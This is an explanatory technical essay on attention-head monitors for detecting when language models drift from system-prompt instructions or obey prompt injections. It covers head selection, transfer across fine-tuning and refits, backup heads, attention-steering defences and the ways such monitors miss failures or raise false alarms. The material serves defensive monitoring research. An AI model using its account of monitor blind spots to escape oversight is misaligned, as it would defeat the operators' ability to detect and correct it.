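RTPurbo, described in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes a more drastic change by giving only 15% of the heads access to the whole text. The remaining heads attend only to the latest 8,192 tokens and the first four, which serve as attention sinks. To find these retrieval heads, the method puts the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measures each head's attention from the second copy to the first. After about 600 steps of training to imitate the original models, the modified Qwen3 models nearly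 matched their accuracy on tests of long-context processing and reasoning. Reading an input of a million tokens was up to 9.36 times as fast.

Zhou and colleagues found that one long document was enough to select these heads reliably. This is compatible with the rapid turnover from token to token, because 15% is a broad selection. In a model with 1,024 heads, 15% is about 154, more than the pool of roughly 100 that contains nearly all the momentary retrieval heads.

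This can seriously mislead a drift monitor. Suppose every head gives a system prompt 0.10 of its attention, not counting the first four tokens. Once the conversation pushes the prompt out of the 8,192-token window, 85% of the heads can no longer attend to it, and the whole-model average falls to 0.015 even if the model is complying perfectly. An instruction-tracking head outside the chosen 15% would also stop working as a signal at that point.

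Even the retrieval heads no longer attend to every token while the model generates text. RTPurbo estimates which tokens will receive most of a head's attention and keeps just enough of them to cover 90% of the total. If a system prompt normally gets a small share, the method may stop that head from attending to it at all.

RTPurbo's results suggest that a model can find distant information using a small fraction of its heads. But the tests mostly involve finding facts in the text or solving problems, so they don't show whether the model would still follow a rule such as "Always reply in French" after this change.

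### Instruction-tracking heads after fine-tuning

No published study seems to have selected instruction-tracking heads by their response to a diversion and then tested the same heads in a fine-tuned version of the model. The closest evidence comes from work on related heads.

Sun and colleagues looked for heads that matter when a model has to write entirely in capital letters. They ran the base model on a prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the tuned model, and measured how much this restored the tuned model's internal representation of the instruction. Switching off a few of the most important heads sharply reduced compliance. In the tuned model, these heads attended to the instruction much more than they did in the base model, and more than random heads did.

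The comparison may exaggerate the effect of tuning, since the researchers selected heads whose outputs made a difference between the two models. Still, it suggests that an operator should not select heads in a base model and then use them in its chat version. The most important heads also differed considerably among the six instructions studied, which included avoiding commas and adding a title. A list based on one instruction may therefore be incomplete even before fine-tuning.

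Further training of a model that already follows instructions may change attention much less. In the *HIPO* experiments, compliance improved a lot while the selected heads' instruction share hardly changed. However, that share started so high that it had little room to rise.

Yang and colleagues searched the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B for heads whose output identifies the task. These heads were in largely the same positions in both versions and had comparable effects on the answers. For most tasks, though, the base model had fewer of them, so a list made from it would miss some of the chat model's heads.

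The best evidence that a list can transfer comes from heads that make a model follow a misleading hint. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added hints such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions that the model would otherwise answer correctly. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting wrong answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

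They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints. The eight heads they had found in Meta's chat version reversed 54% to 73% of the wrong answers in these new models. When the 200 examples were code, the same heads reversed 37% to 58%. The list transferred from one fine-tune to another, but how well depended on the training data.

A list of heads can also transfer while the size of the signal changes. In Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers released intermediate versions, hints had a stronger effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two of these models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Much of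 the change therefore came from how strongly the model attended to different parts of the prompt.

These tests involve one misleading sentence and a single answer, so they resemble a diversion more than gradual drift. But they show why a monitor's threshold needs checking even if its heads are still the right ones. Suppose the chosen heads have an average instruction share of 0.55 when a model complies and 0.15 when it has been diverted, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.35. After fine-tuning, the averages rise to 0.80 and 0.45. The heads may separate the two cases as well as before, with the same AUROC, but the old threshold would now miss most diversions.

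### Training the same design again

The old head positions cannot simply be reused for a newly trained model. They are most likely to carry over to a refit, a model trained again from scratch with the same design and data but a different random start. If heads differ even between refits, they are unlikely to match between models from different companies.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained refits of 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. There were 50 refits of most designs and five of each of the two largest. For each head in one refit, they searched the same layer of another refit for the head with the most similar attention:

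1. Run both refits on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention map, which contains the attention weights from every token to every earlier token and itself.
2. For each pair of heads, compute the cosine similarity of their maps, and average it over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat this with every other refit and average the results.

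The final number is the head's stability. Because the method searches the whole layer, a head can have a stability of 1 even if its counterpart is in a different position in every refit.

In one design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the last layer. Allowing matches from any layer raised the results slightly but didn't change this pattern. Deeper designs had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers.

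This is a problem for monitoring because the middle layers contain many of the heads a monitor would use, including most QRHeads. In later layers, removing less stable heads also tended to damage the model's predictions more than removing stable ones, although these correlations were small and noisy.

High stability doesn't guarantee the same instruction share, either. Suppose two heads divide their attention among a start marker, an instruction and two user tokens. The first gives them 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The cosine similarity is 0.96, mainly because both heads have the same attention sink, but the first head's instruction share is four times the second's.

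Stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, especially in the middle layers. This could be a concern because system prompts and conversations are usually much longer, but part of the decline may come from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads match there. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always to the current one, they match only on the first token. Their similarity therefore falls from 0.20 on a 5-token prompt to 0.02 on a 50-token prompt, even though neither head has changed.

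The training method also mattered. The 0.70 comes from models trained with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights. Bali and colleagues also trained the same designs with AdamW, which adds weight decay, pulling every weight slightly toward zero. This made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer designs and hardly changed how well most models predicted text. Tokui and colleagues used AdamW for all their models, so results from Adam may understate how stable heads are in models trained with AdamW.

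The hidden states were more stable than the heads. Different sets of heads can apparently produce similar information for the rest of the model to use. A monitor that reads hidden states may still not transfer between models, because the similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, ignores rotations. Two models could arrange their information in the same way but store it along entirely different directions. A classifier trained on one model's hidden states would then fail on the other unless someone first mapped one model's directions to the other's.

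### Predictable times, unpredictable places

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a simpler kind of head, the previous-token head, through training. These heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one, which is the first step of the induction circuit. Trott measured this attention at 16 points in the training of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random starts for each size.

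Previous-token heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token attention. In larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier and peaked higher.

The heads' positions were much less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in the third layer with some random starts and in the fourth with others. Across all sizes, they tended toward the middle layers, but too weakly for an operator to know where to look. Trott measured only attention, so the heads may also differ in what they contribute to the output.

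Even the number of specialized heads can vary between refits. In the models that Tokui and colleagues trained with the widest heads, the three refits had nine, four and six retrieval heads out of 24. The proportion also varied with head width. On average, 26% of the heads in these models were retrieval heads, compared with 7% in the models with the narrowest heads. A rule such as "monitor the top 5% of heads" would select about one head in the models with the widest heads and five in those with the narrowest.

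All of these models are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, which have many more layers, learn from far more text, and then go through extensive training as assistants and agents. Results from the small models are also mixed on the likely effect of size. Bali and colleagues found less stable middle layers in deeper models, while Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was more similar among larger ones. A direct answer is unlikely soon, because training several refits of a frontier model to compare their heads would be extremely expensive.

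### Retesting the heads

The procedure for selecting heads transfers to other models better than the list of heads does. Attention Tracker's procedure worked on all five models that Hung and colleagues tested. The settings may still need adjusting for each model. For example, *From Interpretability to Performance* uses a retrieval-score threshold of 0.1 for Llama 3.1 but 0.05 for Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

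Head selection for prompt injection is easy to repeat on a new model. Kawasaki and Lee describe a training set of inputs labelled benign or malicious, and those labels are the same for every model. Repeating the selection for drift is harder because the label depends on whether a particular model broke its instruction. Each new model has to produce its own conversations, and a person or program has to judge the replies again.

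For a derived model, it makes sense to test the old list of heads first. An operator could record every head's instruction share for a few dozen compliant replies and a few dozen that broke the instruction, taken from the same turns. If the old heads still separate the two groups, only the threshold may need to change. If other heads now do much better, a new selection is worthwhile. A newly trained model has no old list, so the operator has to start with the full selection.

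A few dozen replies can reveal only a large loss of accuracy. With 30 replies of each kind, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.90 will typically have a measured AUROC between about 0.82 and 0.98. A sample this size is enough to detect a drop to 0.60 but could easily miss a drop to 0.85.

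## Whether a head's attention shows what the model uses

Retesting can confirm that a head's instruction share still separates compliant replies from replies that break the instruction, but it can't show that the model uses what the head attends to. Attention monitoring is based on the assumption that an instruction has less influence on the reply when it gets less attention, and this can be false for several reasons.

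### Weight and value

A head multiplies each token's value by its attention weight, so a small weight on a large value can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with the same values as in the French example at the start:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.90 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.13 |
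| French | 0.10 | (4, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |

"French" gets a ninth of the start marker's attention but contributes about three times as much to the output.

*CONDUIT* (2026) traces this way of measuring contributions to 2020 work by Kobayashi and colleagues. The method is easy to apply because the model already keeps the values in memory. But length doesn't capture direction, so large contributions can cancel. If two tokens have equal weights and the values (4, 0) and (−4, 0), both contributions are large but the output is zero.

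*Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore includes direction as well:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

In the example, the output is (0.49, 0.09), and the contributions are 0.21 for the start marker and 0.79 for "French". Contributions always add up to 1, like attention weights. When the researchers intervened on the model to find out which tokens mattered, this measure identified those tokens better than measures based on attention alone.

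Correcting for values also affects whether a monitor should exclude attention sinks. Most sinks have small values, but *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value can dominate a head's output. A monitor that always excludes sinks could discard something the model uses.

A head's influence can also change while its attention stays the same. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes an example from a study of how a model assembles words from several tokens. Replacing the outputs of three heads in an early layer closed 39% of the gap between two runs. Nearly all of this effect came from the values. Replacing the attention patterns made almost no difference, so measuring the heads' instruction share would not have revealed the effect.

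Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the model's output is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much Llama 3 8B drew on the subject of a factual question, using a measure that accounts for the value vectors. The model drew on the subject as strongly for one kind of false answer as for correct ones. Similarly, a chatbot could draw heavily on the instruction "Do not discuss prices" and still discuss them.

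### Instructions passed on by later tokens

A head can also get the instruction indirectly. Attention in one layer copies some of the system prompt's content into the vectors of an earlier reply's tokens, and a head in a later layer attends to those tokens instead of the prompt.

Suppose a head gives the system prompt 0.05 of its attention and earlier replies 0.95, and 30% of the content it reads from those replies originally came from the prompt. Then about 0.34 of what it reads comes from the prompt (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30), nearly seven times its instruction share. This rough estimate ignores differences in the sizes of the value vectors.

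The visible text can also carry an instruction. Three replies in French make a chatbot more likely to continue in French, even if no head attends to the system prompt. Either kind of relay might explain why some of the models that Dongre and colleagues tracked in 2026 kept acting on a goal that received almost no attention.

### How quickly a prompt fades

Xiang measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's hidden states. Xiang added the same human-written text after each of two prompts and compared the hidden states at matching positions in that text. Using the same text ensures that any difference comes from the prompts, rather than from differences between continuations the model wrote itself.

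The main tests used four kinds of pairs, with 100 of each: sentences that differed in one word, paraphrases, translations between English and French, and unrelated sentences. Eight Wikipedia passages followed each pair. The tests covered Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The difference between the hidden states shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens t since the prompt:

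difference ∝ t^(−α)

In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so when t grows tenfold, the difference falls to 20–28% of its earlier size. If attention were spread evenly, the prompt's share would fall to about 10% of its earlier size. Measuring only this dilution would therefore overstate how much the model had lost.

Models with random weights lost the prompt more slowly, with an α of about 0.2 to 0.5, so training apparently makes models lose earlier text faster. The rate depended little on how much the prompts differed. In the last layer measured in Pythia 160M, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in a single word.

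Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem requires some conditions on the model, and its constant is so large that it gives no useful bound at the lengths tested. The exponents for trained models were measured, not derived from the proof.

### Direct and relayed influence

To trace the prompt's influence, Xiang split the attention heads' output into two parts. The direct part comes from attending to the prompt, and the relayed part comes from attending to later tokens that already carry some of that influence.

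In untrained Pythia 160M, relay made up 73% to 97% of the squared difference that remained late in the text, in every layer after the first. After training, it made up 41% to 56%. The figures after training are less reliable because the two parts partly cancel each other. In the deeper layers, the parts shrank with exponents of about 0.4 and 0.2, while their sum shrank faster, with an exponent of about 0.6.

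Xiang calls attention weights misleading. Attention to the prompt predicted the rate of decay only around steps 512 to 1,000 of 143,000 in training. Before that, it did not capture the prompt's indirect influence. Afterwards, attention sinks received much of the weight but carried nothing specific to the prompt. Weighting attention by the value vectors did not solve the problem.

The generated text kept some properties of the prompt much longer than others. In an early test on three scenes, Xiang let the models write freely and trained a simple classifier to tell from a short stretch of text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect changes of detail, wording or genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia 160M (chance is 0.5).

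But when the text after the prompt was fixed, the prompt's language faded from the hidden states about as fast as the effect of changing a single word. So the language persisted mainly because each new word followed text already in that language. For the French chatbot, a low instruction share may be harmless while the recent replies are in French. It could become a problem after one English reply, because the recent text would no longer support the instruction, but Xiang did not test this.

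### Adding attention to the prompt

If attention weights are a poor gauge of what the model uses, changing them might have little effect. Xiang tested this by raising attention to the prompt as the text grew. The method multiplies each prompt token's weight by (n/P)^s, where n is the number of tokens in the context and P the number in the prompt, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For a 20-token prompt in a 2,000-token context, the factor is 10 at strength s = 0.5 and 100 at s = 1.

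As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for the last layer measured in Pythia 160M.

| Strength | α, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | α, later text boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting attention to the prompt slowed the decay much more than the control did, so attention to the prompt affects how long its influence lasts. The control also slowed the decay, which makes sense because the tokens just after the prompt relay some of its content.

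The boost also changed behavior. Xiang told the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the boost at s = 0.5, the share of samples entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In the eight-turn conversations with the 1.5B model, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% and 91% with two milder boosts, but with 32 conversations per setting, these gains could be due to chance.

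As a side effect, the 1.5B model started discussing the instruction itself in the second half of between 56% and 69% of its long single replies, up from 19%. Much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to keep writing.

In another version of the boost, Xiang set a separate strength for each head so that its attention to a typical prompt token would stop falling. In the trained model, the prompt's influence then grew slightly as the text got longer, and perplexity rose by at least 140%. This version shows most clearly that attention can be a cause of the prompt's influence without measuring its size.

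All these models are tiny by current standards, and the decay measurements used models without chat training and continuations unrelated to the prompts. A large model trained on conversations may preserve its system prompt much better, so the exponents shouldn't be used to predict when a current chatbot will drift.

### Similar attention, different outcomes

A more direct test is to compare attention between runs where the model complies and runs where it doesn't. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, using harmful requests surrounded by text meant to make a model answer them. Complying here means giving the harmful answer, so the model follows its training when it refuses.

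In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the text surrounding a request drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. This did not support the hypothesis that the models would comply when the request's tokens attended more to the surrounding text than to one another. The strength of the attention sink and how evenly the heads spread their attention did not distinguish compliance from refusal either.

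A second experiment used 100 replies sampled from each model on one fixed prompt. Simple classifiers on the hidden states from the first ten tokens of the reply predicted the outcome well for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but much less well for Mistral 7B. The Llama and Gemma hidden states therefore contained information about the outcome that the coarse attention measures had not captured.

In this design, any monitor that reads only the last input token would give all 100 runs the same score, even though some replies complied and others refused. The runs share a prompt, so every head has the same attention at that token in every run.

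Gautam and colleagues then switched off the heads whose output changed most in length when the surrounding text was added. This substantially reduced compliance with harmful requests, while behavior on harmless prompts stayed close to normal. Milder changes, such as halving or doubling a head's output or shifting its attention scores, had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that mattered when switched off.

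So some heads affected the outcome even though the overall attention ratio did not predict it. A coarse ratio, like a whole-model average, can miss a difference confined to a few heads. Selected heads may do better, as they did in Attention Tracker on attacks that the models obeyed.

### Steering one head or all of them

If a few heads controlled instruction following, raising their attention to the instruction should be enough to make the model follow it better. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) tested this in *Spotlight Your Instructions* with a method called SpotLight. When the share of a head's attention on the instruction is below a target, usually 0.10, the method multiplies the instruction's weights by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. A share of 0.04 becomes 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.094. The method leaves heads already above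 the target unchanged.

With SpotLight applied to every head, Llama 3.1 8B followed all the instructions in 51% of IFEval prompts, up from 42%. SpotLight improved all seven models tested. On five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3% with SpotLight and 18.2% without it.

Steering fewer heads was much less dependable:

| Heads steered in Llama 3.1 8B | Result on IFEval |
|---|---|
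| One head in one layer | Erratic, often worse than no steering |
| All heads in one layer | Erratic, often worse than no steering |
| The same head position in every layer | Better than no steering |
| All heads | Best |

A head's position within its layer has no fixed meaning, so the third row amounts to steering one arbitrary head in each of the 32 layers. This worked better than steering all 32 heads of one layer, which suggests that spreading the change across layers matters more than the number of heads. The experiment did not test a carefully chosen group, such as the three heads that Attention Tracker selected in Llama 3 8B.

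*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses training to set how much each head's attention changes. Every head gets a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to trusted and untrusted text before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's instruction and a web page, gates of 1 and 0.1 raise the instruction's share from 0.50 to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 0.91. The model's original weights stay fixed, and the gates add only 46,080 parameters to Llama 3.3 70B.

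After training, most heads attended relatively less to untrusted text, but a minority attended to it more. The largest changes in Llama 3.3 70B were in layers 15 to 40 and near the end of the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the changes were spread more evenly. Shilov and colleagues conclude that instruction following involves many heads and layers, but they warn that gate values alone don't show what a head does.

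With only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported planted instructions in 28.2% of cases, compared with 11.0% without gates. With only the gates that reduced this attention, it correctly reported them in 3.6%. A model may have to attend closely to a planted instruction to recognize it, so more attention to untrusted text is not always a sign of failure.

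Giving every head the same gate worked less well than using learned gates. On AgentDojo's agent tasks, a strong uniform gate reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B carried out planted instructions to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of its own tasks. With learned gates, it carried out planted instructions 1.1% of the time and completed 59.6% of its own tasks.

There is some evidence that instruction following depends on a more compact mechanism. Shilov and colleagues cite Causal Head Gating, a 2025 method used to identify a separable set of heads for instruction following. Switching off that set disabled the ability while largely preserving others. Even when a behavior depends on a limited set of heads, it can be hard to improve by adjusting any one of them.

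### Backup heads

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence that Franco and colleagues used, in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Three heads did most of the copying of "Mary" into the answer, but ablating all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5%.

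Once the main heads were ablated, backup heads that had contributed little took over copying the name. Retrieval heads also partly compensate for one another. So if ablating a head changes nothing, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using it.

Suppose three instruction-tracking heads supply most of the information that keeps a chatbot speaking French, and six backup heads can replace them. Ablating the three leaves the replies in French, so an operator might wrongly conclude that they don't matter. Ablating all nine would reveal that the model depends on these heads, but the operator first has to find the six backups, perhaps by checking which heads' outputs change after the first ablation.

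Backup heads could also cause false alarms. If the main heads stop attending to the instruction on an unusual prompt and the backups take over, the focus score falls even though the chatbot still complies. In GPT-2 small, backups took over after researchers had removed the main heads, so it is less clear whether this happens when the main heads are still in place.

The same study found heads that attended strongly to "Mary" and made the model less likely to write the name. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses a word.

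### Alarms and targets for intervention

Whether these problems matter depends on what the heads are for. An alarm only has to predict when the model will break its instruction. A target for intervention has to change what the model does. Suppose a chatbot replies in French 90% of the time, and an operator tests two heads:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction share before French replies | 0.50 | 0.30 |
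| Instruction share before English replies | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Replies in French after ablating the head | 90% | 20% |
| Use as an alarm | Good | None |
| Use as a target | No evidence | Possible |

Head A may only react to the same change that causes the English replies, or a backup may take over when it is ablated. Either way, it is useful for monitoring. Head B is necessary for the French replies, but its attention never changes, so the failures may come from a change in the values it reads or from a later part of the model.

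Using a head's attention as an alarm and using the head as a target for intervention require different tests. An alarm has to separate compliant from non-compliant replies in new conversations, compared at the same turns. Testing a target requires intervening on the head, comparing the effect with that of intervening on random heads, and checking that the model keeps its other abilities. Retrieval heads pass much of the second test for copying, but that doesn't make their attention a good alarm for drift.

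An alarm based on a head with no known causal role can become unreliable when the inputs change. Suppose head A's share falls mainly because customers start pasting long English emails into the chat, and these emails also make the chatbot switch to English. The alarm works for these emails. But if customers start pasting long French emails instead, the share will still fall while the replies stay in French, so the alarms will be false.

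Changing attention can also fail to produce the intended behavior. Gautam and colleagues trained models so that every head's attention on a prompt with misleading text would match its attention on the clean prompt. This almost eliminated the influence of suggested answers on new multiple-choice questions. They tried the same approach on conversations in which a user rejects every answer for 20 turns. For ordinary requests, a judge model rated 84.8% of Gemma 3 27B's final replies as highly distressed, up from 62.4%. Training on calm replies instead reduced the share to zero.

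They suggest that attention matching failed because most of a long conversation has no clean counterpart to match. Gradual drift has the same problem, since no single piece of text causes it.

An operator who wants the system to correct drift automatically needs both an alarm and an intervention, but the two don't have to use the same heads. The alarm could monitor three heads, and when it goes off, SpotLight could raise the share of attention given to the instructions in every head.
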